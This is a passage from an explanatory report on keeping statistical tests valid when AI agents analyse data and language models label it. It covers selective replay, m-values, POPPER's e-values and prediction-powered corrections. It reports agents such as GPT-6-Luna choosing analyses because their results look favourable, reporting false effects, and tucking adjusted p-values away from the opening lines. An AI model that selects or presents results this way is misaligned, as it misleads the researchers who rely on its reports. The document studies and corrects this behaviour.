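Repeated runs of an agent can also be less independent than separate teams. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the overlap in analysis choices between pairs of fitted models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was about 0.45 for both human teams and Claude Code, but 0.70 for Codex. Agreement among twenty Codex runs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among twenty human teams, just as correlated judges provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges.

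## Statistical corrections for analyses chosen after seeing the data

There are four remedies for using the same data to choose an analysis and to test it. A researcher can fix the analysis before seeing the data, or measure how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result and adjust the p-value. They can also compare the reported result with those of other defensible analyses, or use a measure of evidence that stays valid while an agent decides what to test next. These remedies address only how the analysis was chosen, so a correctly adjusted p-value can still support a false claim if the data are biased or the comparison is confounded.

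### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypothesis, sample, variables and test in a dated plan before they see the data. If they follow the plan, the test keeps its nominal false positive rate. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees, before anyone knows the result, to publish the study, which removes much of the incentive to find something significant.

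*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Honest testing could hardly produce a rate of 96%, because the tests would need 96% power even if every hypothesis were true. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, honest testing would produce a rate of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true, and about 5% of the positive results would then be false.

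In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar drop in large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, when trials seldom registered their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000.

Both studies count positive results, not false positives, and neither assigned preregistration at random. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, and heart treatments may have become harder to improve on. But the differences are large and in the direction expected from selective analysis.

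A researcher can explore first and still get a valid test by setting aside part of the data, letting the agent search the rest, and running the one chosen analysis on the held-out part. Testing on less data reduces power, so a test with 80% power on a full dataset has about 51% on half of it. In the worked example, where 10% of hypotheses are true, searching gave a false discovery rate of 85%. Testing on a held-out half would reduce that to 47%, compared with 36% for a test fixed in advance and run on all the data.

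Like a person's preregistered plan, a fully specified prompt fixes an agent's analysis before it sees the data. Gunsilius and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna to report one named regression on the immigration data whatever the result. It did so in all 200 reruns on different subsets of the data, whether or not the regression was significant, so the regression's p-value needed no correction.

A partly specified prompt offers much less protection. Luna reported false effects 98% of the time in the simulated trials, even though the instructions fixed the type of regression and the standard errors. The gap between the personas remained when Miao and colleagues told agents which measure of immigration and which welfare score to use, because the agents could still choose the sample, controls and model.

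Fixing the analysis in advance also loses much of an agent's usefulness, since the researcher has to foresee problems that the agent might have found in the data. And a plan isn't blind if its author already knows the results. A model may have read published results from a public dataset during training. If so, neither a plan it writes nor a held-out portion of that dataset is independent of what it knows. In the restaurant experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original minimum-wage study in 18.7% of its sessions, although nobody had told it where the data came from.

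### Rerunning the agent to measure selection

Gunsilius and colleagues propose selective replay, a method for estimating how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. It relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can analyse a dataset again with no memory of its first attempt.

An ordinary p-value assumes a fixed analysis. The reader of an agent's report needs the probability, if there is no effect, of a result this strong given that the agent chose to report this analysis. Let u be the reported p-value. By Bayes' rule:

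P(p ≤ u, given that the agent chose the analysis) = P(p ≤ u) × P(agent chooses it, given p ≤ u) / P(agent chooses it)

If there is no effect, the first term on the right is simply u. The remaining ratio is λ, which is how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when its result looks at least this favourable than it is in general. So:

Corrected p-value = λ × p

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02 and λ is 3. The corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Suppose also that there are 10,000 datasets with no effect. The agent chooses this analysis on 10% of all the datasets, which is 1,000, but on 30% of the 200 where it gives p ≤ 0.02, which is 60. When the analysis is reported, it therefore gives p ≤ 0.02 in 6% of cases instead of 2%.

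If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent chooses the analysis only when the result is at least as favourable as the one observed, the corrected p-value is 1 and the result provides no evidence.

To estimate λ, the researcher saves the code of the chosen analysis and runs it on random subsets of the data. Subsets that give a p-value at least as small as the reported one form the favourable group, and the rest form the unfavourable group. The researcher then reruns the agent, with its original prompt, on subsets from both groups. After each rerun, the agent records which model and null hypothesis it used and compares them with those of the original analysis.

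The saved code runs in almost no time, while an agent sometimes took 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis. Sorting the subsets into two groups first lets the researcher divide the slow agent reruns sensibly between them, which cut the number of reruns needed by a factor of three to five.

If the agent chooses the original analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable reruns and a₀ of the unfavourable ones, then:

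Corrected p-value = p·a₁ / [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀]

In the immigration briefing, where Luna led with support for the unemployed, the p-value was 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable reruns and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The formula gives a λ of 2.4 and a corrected p-value of about 0.03. The result stayed significant even after allowing for the limited number of reruns, so detecting selection doesn't always mean discarding the finding.

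The subsets have to look like ordinary datasets. The usual bootstrap draws rows with replacement, which leaves duplicates that an agent might notice, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw without replacement. They also changed the sample sizes in the accompanying documentation, because early agents spent time trying to explain the mismatch.

### How well replay works

The table gives false positive rates on data with no effects. In the first row, a simple program replaces the agent. The program looks at six outcomes and reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so the right correction is known exactly.

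| Who chose the analysis | Reruns per dataset | False positive rate before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 200 | 22% (expected) | 4.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna, simulated trials | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, simulated trials | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna, data from three real studies with a sham treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

With the simple program, replay gave the same verdict as the exact correction on 98% of datasets. Its estimates were much rougher with Luna on the simulated trials. Luna chose its original analysis in about 10% of favourable reruns and only 0.3% of unfavourable ones. The median λ was 19 across datasets with matches in both groups. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the method had no estimate and counted the result as not significant. This partly explains the low false positive rate.

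Replay has less statistical power than a test fixed in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of that outcome fixed in advance detected the effect 78.8% of the time, while replay with 240 reruns kept 49.5% of Luna's findings. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%.

Replay could lower the false discovery rate, which is the share of significant findings that come from datasets with no effect. If 10% of datasets contain the smaller effect, Luna's false discovery rate falls from about 90% to 27% with the 2.0% false positive rate measured at 240 reruns, or to 48% if the actual false positive rate after correction is the nominal 5%. Many findings would still be false because replay can correct for searching but can't make true hypotheses more common.

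On the restaurant data, Luna reported that the minimum-wage rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Correcting with Luna's λ of 1.72 raised the p-value to 0.043, but its upper confidence limit was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the corrected test. For the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol, a λ of 1.98 raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.053. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, λ was 1.00, so the p-value remained 0.041.

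Another experiment shows that readers can't tell from a report alone how much correction a result needs. Besides the fixed rule of reporting one named regression, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna two other rules for choosing from the same menu of 108 regressions. One was to report whichever had the most negative test statistic. The other, which imitated pressure from a client, was to report the named regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. On the full data, all three rules led to the same regression with p = 0.026, but the corrected p-values were 0.026 for the fixed rule, 0.035 for the most negative result and 0.366 for client pressure.

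### What replay takes for granted

Replay's guarantee holds approximately, in large samples, and depends on the agent's selection being stable. Because the subsets are smaller than the full dataset, often a tenth of its size, the guarantee also requires the λ measured on them to be at least as large as the one that applied to the original choice. This condition can fail if the agent was responding to a pattern that is visible in the full data but hidden by noise in a small subset. More reruns don't fix this, because they only make the estimate of the wrong λ more precise.

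For the correction to be valid, the researcher must also write the prompt before seeing any results and not change it afterwards. If the researcher reads the first result, asks the agent to try another outcome and repeats this until something looks good, the researcher has made part of the selection, and nobody can replay that part. Much everyday work with agents is done this way.

The method works only if the agent chooses the original analysis often enough to measure. A request to "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis on almost every subset. The method also assumes that the rows, or the groups of rows drawn together, are independent, which rules out most time series and maps. It also depends on the agent running its analysis correctly and describing it accurately. In the restaurant experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check whether Luna's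 analyses really matched.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often adjust for the number of tests without being asked. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. Both limit the chance of getting even one false positive if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis they might report.

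An agent usually counts only the tests it happened to run. In the restaurant experiment, Sol counted 26, and Holm's method raised the p-value of its finding from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. Yet the list of 26 was too short for the correction to be valid. On subsets of the data, Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests, and between 25% and 36% of its reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. A complete list would have needed at least the 129 different analyses that appeared across the reruns, and multiplying 0.027 by 38 or more already gives the maximum p-value of 1. Replay corrects only for how much Sol's choice depended on the result, which gives a p-value of 0.053.

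Agents also apply corrections inconsistently. On the simulated trials with no effects, Luna adjusted 58% of its significant main findings, while the other three models adjusted nearly all of theirs. Even then, only 7% to 25% of reports gave the adjusted value in their opening lines, where a reader would most likely see it.

Correcting for a long list of tests can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets that contained a real effect and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and for none in the other nine, and it kept 30 of the 49 findings. A correction based on the distribution of p-values for that analysis when Sol chose it on data with no real effect kept 39, including all 30 of Sol's.

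### Comparing a result with the analyses not reported

Replay changes the data and watches whether the agent makes the same choice. Miao and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the data fixed and ask how unusual the reported result is among those that other reasonable analyses would have given. Their measure is the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

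If 2% of the analyses in a reference set give a result at or below the reported one, m is 0.04. For a result drawn at random from the set, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like a p-value when there is no effect.

The reference set is hard to get because people rarely record the analyses they discard. Miao and colleagues build it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes several personas, some with opposing beliefs and one neutral. Several agents then work under each persona and log every specification they fit, not just the one they would report. Other agents repair errors and remove analyses with major methodological flaws. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after this review. The total cost was about $100.

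The middle 95% of the surviving analyses had z-statistics between −5.3 and 2.9, a range that includes both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones. Measured in effect sizes, the range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval. For this question, the choice of analysis added far more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

Miao and colleagues then placed 897 specifications from 42 human teams in this distribution. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, which puts them in the most extreme 5% of the reference set, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Random draws would have given 5% and 1%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses and 16.7% of the agents' analyses were this extreme.

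Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also reflect differences in how people and agents work. About a fifth of the human specifications used kinds of model that the agents never tried. The reference set had also passed a methodological review, while the human results needed only a usable z-statistic to be included. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. A z-statistic that extreme could come from a determined search for a strong result or from standard errors that are too small.

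An extreme m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. Every analysis in the reference set had passed review, yet about 5% of them have m-values below 0.05 by definition, and the best analysis may be among them. If 97 of 100 analysts overlook a variable that distorts the result and three control for it, the three correct answers will look extreme. The m-value measures how common a result is among the analyses sampled, which can help in deciding which results to check more closely but not in determining which are true.

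The m-value also depends on which agents are in the reference set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make a very negative result look ordinary without any change to the data or analysis. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with a different agent and model, and the human results kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The two sets matched on 93% of classifications of results as extreme or not, but a reference set that flagged nothing would have matched on 86.5%.

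An ordinary m-value doesn't prove that an analysis was selected honestly either. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated one for Luna's immigration finding using 811 analyses from 60 runs. It was 0.23, which is unremarkable, even though replay had shown that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked this good. The result didn't stand out because most of the other analyses pointed in the same direction.

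### Evidence that accumulates from test to test

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built the correction into the investigation itself, whereas replay and the m-value are both applied after the agent has reported a result. Their system, POPPER, is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute claims. It starts with a broad hypothesis, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune signal, and tests a series of its consequences.

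POPPER combines the results using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence against the null. The chance of a payout of 20 or more when the null is true is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1 (Markov's inequality). Rejecting the null only when the e-value reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%.

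A p-value can be turned into an e-value with a simple formula:

e = 0.5/√p

If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of this quantity is exactly 1, as the definition requires. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. Their e-values are 5, 2.5 and about 3.54, which multiply to about 44. This exceeds the threshold of 20, so the hypothesis is accepted at a 5% error rate. None of the three tests would have been enough alone, since a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 or lower to reach 20.

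Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout of one bet on the next. If each bet is fair given everything that happened before it, the total can't grow on average while the null is true. This holds even if the agent looks at earlier results, chooses what to test next and stops at any point. Rerunning a 5% test until one result is significant, however, raises the false positive rate above 5%.

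This flexibility weakens the error guarantee. For the same three tests, Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, would give a combined p-value of about 0.0007, while the e-value of 44 guarantees only an error rate of 1/44, or about 0.023. But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that their number was fixed in advance. With e-values, weak results also count against the hypothesis. A test with p = 1 has an e-value of 0.5, which halves the combined e-value.

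### How POPPER performed

In POPPER, one agent proposes each test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the columns, not the data. A second model scores the test's relevance to the main hypothesis, and a third agent writes and runs the code. For the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2, the first test gave p = 1 and the second p = 0.0088, for a running total of 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.8, above the threshold of 10 that Huang and colleagues used for a 10% error rate.

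They tested the system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 86 published findings from six fields and on two sets of claims about genes and immune signals. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The false positive rates in the table should all be at most 10%.

| Method | False positive rate: published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power, in the same order |
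|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74%, 80%, 65% |

POPPER's false positive rate stayed close to its target, and both safeguards mattered. An ordinary coding agent had fewer false positives, at 7.8%, 0% and 0%, but it detected only 38%, 1% and 2% of the true hypotheses. The choice of model also made a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, because the mathematics can't correct for agents that produce invalid p-values. All the models tested are much less capable than today's.

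Shuffling makes the test easy because it removes every link between variables, including the misleading ones. In real data, a gene may correlate with an immune signal because both depend on a third factor. The reported error rates don't measure how often POPPER would accept a false hypothesis because of such a correlation.

Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, each of whom worked on two of 18 interleukin-2 claims. POPPER and the experts did not differ significantly in false positives or power, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. The comparison included only nine true and nine false claims, so it could have missed a large difference.

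A single irrelevant test can produce a false positive, as one case from POPPER shows. The system was testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2. The agent running the test instead looked at variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. It got a very small p-value and counted it as evidence for the hypothesis. The arithmetic was correct, but the test was irrelevant. One such result with p = 0.000001 has an e-value of 500, enough to outweigh several tests that found no evidence.

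Of 128 failures, including missed true hypotheses, 35.9% involved misreading a p-value, 28.1% involved ineffective tests, and 17.2% involved tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. The relevance check was somewhat lenient, rating about 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

Huang and colleagues found no p-hacking in these failures, but the design allows it, because the agent that runs a test can see the data and may revise its approach after looking at the result. If it does so to get a smaller p-value, the e-value calculated from it will also be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the model learned nothing about the data in training, which is doubtful for public databases. Fa and Culjak add that POPPER has only reanalysed existing data, whereas separating rival explanations often takes a new experiment.

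In the worked example, POPPER's interleukin-2 figures would give 58 true findings and about 74 false ones, a false discovery rate of 56%. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that if every hypothesis given to the system were false, every discovery would be false.

Huang and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate directly with the e-BH procedure, but leave this for future work. The procedure accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k of those e-values are at least M/(kα), M is the number of hypotheses tested, and α is the target false discovery rate. Accepting 50 of 1,000 hypotheses at a target rate of 10% would require each of the 50 to have an e-value of at least 200. POPPER stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 10, so it would have to gather much more evidence for each one.

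## Combining human and model labels without biasing the result

Correcting for how an analysis was chosen doesn't help if the data are wrong, and in much current research a language model produces part of the data. To find out whether one party's manifestos are further right than another's, or whether remote jobs pay more, a researcher writes a prompt describing the category and has the model label thousands of texts. The researcher then usually runs an ordinary statistical test on the labels as if every one were correct.

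### How accurate labels create a false effect

Suppose a researcher compares 5,000 posts by supporters of party A with 5,000 by supporters of party B, and 30% of the posts on each side are hostile. The model labels party A's posts perfectly but misses one in ten of party B's hostile posts, perhaps because they use more irony. It therefore labels 30% of party A's posts as hostile and 27% of party B's. Only 150 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, an accuracy of 98.5%, yet the difference has a p-value of about 0.0009. In repeated samples, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 91% of the time.

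With 1,000 posts instead of 10,000, the same three-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.29. Labelling more posts shrinks the standard error but leaves the model's error unchanged, so a larger dataset makes the false finding more likely.

If the model missed one in ten hostile posts on both sides, its accuracy would fall to 97%, but the false difference would disappear. Errors can create a false difference when they are related to the comparison; otherwise they mostly weaken real effects.

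In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 health records from a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older drug. Two sets of labels gave estimates further from the true effect than a less accurate set with 15% random errors. The true effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale, and the labels with random errors gave 0.62. The estimate was 0.37 with labels that were 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the new drug and almost none among the others. It was 1.43 with labels that were 93.8% accurate, where most of the missed side effects were among patients on the older drug.

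Real labels can have the same problem. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model rarely marked an office job as remote, so it would have passed the usual check, in which a researcher reads some of the postings marked remote and counts the mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote postings, often long ones that mentioned remote work only once. Long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs, and the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. Using the model's labels, the estimated pay advantage of remote work was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction.

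### How often model labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging a tweet's stance or a manifesto's ideology, for which human labels already existed. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

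The table gives results for three of the models and for labels assigned at random. The false positive column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two columns cover those for which the human labels showed a significant difference.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Significant in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
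| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models missed fewer real effects but didn't produce fewer false ones. All 18 models had false positive rates between 26% and 33%. Random labels had a much lower rate because they rarely create a difference between groups, which suggests that the models' errors were systematic.

If GPT-4o's rates applied to the worked example, in which 10% of hypotheses are true, about 79% of the significant findings would be false or point the wrong way. A test on correct labels would give 36%.

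These rates apply to a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt and accepts the result. A researcher who wants a particular answer can get a wrong result far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Among the hypotheses with a significant difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Even when choosing from only the seven best models, a researcher could get a false positive for about 70% of hypotheses.

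Even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, but the conclusions drawn from them were wrong half the time. Few researchers would notice, because validation is often missing. Baumann and colleagues found 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling, and 48 of them disregarded validation.

### Objections and newer models

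Dallas Card's reply to this study, *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely with the model and prompt but questions the error rates. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as the truth, but a strong model may sometimes be right where crowd workers or students were wrong.

Card also doubts many of the hypotheses. About half came from features such as whether a text contained a certain word, rather than from the datasets' original information, such as an author's sex or party. The word itself can influence the model's label and so cause the kind of error that creates false differences.

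A non-significant result on human labels also doesn't mean there is no effect, because almost any two groups of texts differ slightly. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's give p = 0.04, the study counts a false positive, although the two results are nearly the same. Card would have preferred more use of random splits of the texts, where the true difference is known to be zero. False positive rates came close to 70% for hypotheses whose human p-values were just above 0.05, so the 79% above is probably too high. The finding that a researcher can choose among conflicting results is more secure, because it doesn't depend on which labels are right.

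Later work with newer models supports that finding, though less dramatically. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in American schools, replacing human essay scores with scores from eight models. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model that agreed best with the human scorers didn't give the estimate closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, the original labels showed that broadcasts linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight reversed it.

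In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) avoided human judgement by using tasks with known answers. They asked 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, which of 100 peer reviews AI had written. The reviews were all from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct answer was none. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked no reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but marked 11% to 13% when given them in batches of ten. The five newest models stayed below the researchers' 3% threshold for a false effect with every combination that gave usable answers.

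In the other task, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day actually had fewer in about 50% of pairs, and the researchers counted an estimate of 53% or more as a false effect. That threshold is low for 100 pairs, since coin flips would reach it about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 false effects they counted reached the 59% needed for statistical significance.

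Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their prompt and analysis, then run them on the next eligible model released. This would have stopped about 73% of the false effects in each task. On the food diaries, however, only 24% of all combinations crossed the threshold, so about three-quarters of the false effects would have disappeared in the next model by chance.

### Correcting the model with a random sample of human labels

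A researcher can keep the model's labels and still get a valid result by having people label a random sample of the texts. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the human average, and the researcher subtracts that error from the model's result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this approach *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple share:

Corrected share = model's share over all texts + (human share − model's share on the sample)

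Suppose a model marks 40% of 10,000 texts as positive. On a further 500 texts drawn at random from the same source, it marks 41% and people mark 35%. The corrected share is 40 + (35 − 41) = 34%.

The standard error has to cover uncertainty in both the model's average and the correction. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 14% of the 500 texts. The difference between their labels is then 1 or −1 for 14% of texts and 0 for the rest, with an average of −0.06, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364. The variance of the model's labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. So:

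Standard error = √(0.1364/500 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

| Estimate | Share positive | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 40% | 0.5 points | 39.0% to 41.0% |
| 500 human labels alone | 35% | 2.1 points | 30.8% to 39.2% |
| Corrected | 34% | 1.7 points | 30.6% to 37.4% |
| Corrected, with the best weight | 34.3% | 1.5 points | 31.3% to 37.4% |

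The interval from the model's labels alone is the narrowest and most misleading, because it doesn't account for the model's errors. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 770 human labels, so using the model saved people from labelling about 270 more texts.

The gain depends on how often the model agrees with people. If they disagreed on more than about 22% of texts in this example, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight, λ, wherever they appear. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and 0 leaves only the human labels. With the right weight, the estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. The best weight in this example is about 0.66.

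### Extending the correction to regressions

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions by giving every text a corrected label. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, start with a prediction, g, of the human label, based on the model's label and other information about the text. If people have labelled the text, the method adds the difference between their label, Y, and the prediction, divided by the probability, π, that the text would enter the sample:

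Corrected label = g + (Y − g)/π

Texts without a human label keep the model's prediction. If people label a random 5% of texts, each labeled text represents 20 texts, so the researcher multiplies the difference between its human label and its prediction by 20 and adds the result to the prediction. A text with a prediction of 1 and a human label of 0 gets a corrected label of 1 − 20 = −19. That value is meaningless for a single text, but the errors cancel out on average, so the researcher can run the regression on the corrected labels.

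In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% accurate labels without a correction gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction restored coverage and also kept bias low on 18 real datasets.

A correction would remove the false difference between the two parties. If people labelled 250 random posts from each party, they would find about seven or eight hostile posts from party B that the model had missed. This would raise the estimate for party B by about three points, back to 30%. Because the model is so accurate, the difference between the parties would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the human labels alone.

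*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates free software for both methods. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), researchers can also make the correction more efficient by keeping the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice.

### How well corrections work with few human labels

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positive rates of 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference, a related correction in which people mainly label texts the model has probably mislabelled, brought the rate down to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than mixing labels without a correction did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels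 gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%.

The uncorrected mixtures find more real effects partly because they treat uncertain labels as certain, which also leads them to find false effects. Card argues that it is fairer to compare the corrections with human labels alone. In theory, a well-weighted correction should do at least as well as those labels, and he finds it puzzling that the corrections did worse. He also cites a study by Yang, Xu and others in which design-based supervised learning needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped. Corrections may do poorly with few labels because their guarantees apply to large samples, while a researcher with 100 labels must use them both to train the predictor and to estimate its errors.

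Thomas and colleagues point out that correcting for errors in model labels doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a researcher can still try 20 prompts, correct each result and report the most favourable. Researchers can avoid this by using separate texts to choose the prompt before anyone sees the main result.

It also avoids a technical problem. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the model and prompt don't depend on the human-labelled sample. If a researcher has adjusted the prompt until the model's labels agree with those 500 human labels, the model will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

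### If the sample isn't random

The correction assumes that the model's errors in the sample are representative of its errors across all the texts. Suppose people label the 500 texts that look hardest, and the model's positive share is 12 points too high on these texts instead of 6. The corrected share would be 28% instead of 34%, and its confidence interval would not account for this bias. A sample of easy texts would make the correction too small.

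People can still label more of the hard texts if the researcher sets the probability of choosing each text. Dividing by that probability, as in the formula above, corrects for the oversampling. But every text must have some chance of being chosen. If people check only the texts on which two models disagree, the sample will leave out every text where both models make the same mistake.

In his remote-work study, Farahat sampled both postings marked as remote and unmarked ones in every group of similar jobs, because a sample of only the marked postings could not have revealed the 55% that the model missed.

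### If the human labels are wrong

A correction moves the result towards whatever the people recorded. If they overstate the share of positive texts by three percentage points, the corrected share will also be three points too high on average, and more human labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If their mistakes differ between the groups being compared, the corrected comparison will again show a false effect.

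Knowing the outcome can cause such mistakes. In Farahat's data, the link between pay and a reader's remote labels was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden, a difference that was suggestive but not conclusive. Official records can be wrong too. Of the postings that the model marked as remote but the employer-completed field did not, 86% were remote according to their text.

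*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction for projects in which ordinary coders label the sample and an expert reviews part of it. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, the confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, and the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone. The expert must review some texts on which the coders agree, because the coders may have made the same mistake. For subjective categories such as hostility, the method recovers only what the expert would have decided, whether or not the expert's definition is a good one.

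### If there are no human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) say in *Large Language Models* that economists can deal with a model's labelling errors only by collecting validation data. If that is impossible, they strongly advise against using the model's labels.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) offers an alternative that uses three or more models. If the models make mistakes independently, researchers can estimate each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, and those rates are enough to correct the result. In the example above, the model marks 88.6% of the truly positive texts and 15.4% of the others. If it marks 40% of all texts, the true share is (0.40 − 0.154)/(0.886 − 0.154), or about 34%, the same as the estimate based on human labels.

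Models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Egami and Shin therefore require models' errors to be independent only among texts with similar measured features, such as length, style and difficulty, and provide tests of that assumption. Shared mistakes that those features don't capture still bias the result. If all three models mislabel the same ironic posts from party B, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the false difference between the parties remains.

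## Checking claims against sources, logs and fixed computation

The statistical corrections described so far assume that someone ran the reported regression, that the labels exist and that the cited papers are real. Any of these assumptions can be false in a report written by a language model. Checking them requires evidence from outside the report, such as a library database or a log of what the agent did.

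### Invented references

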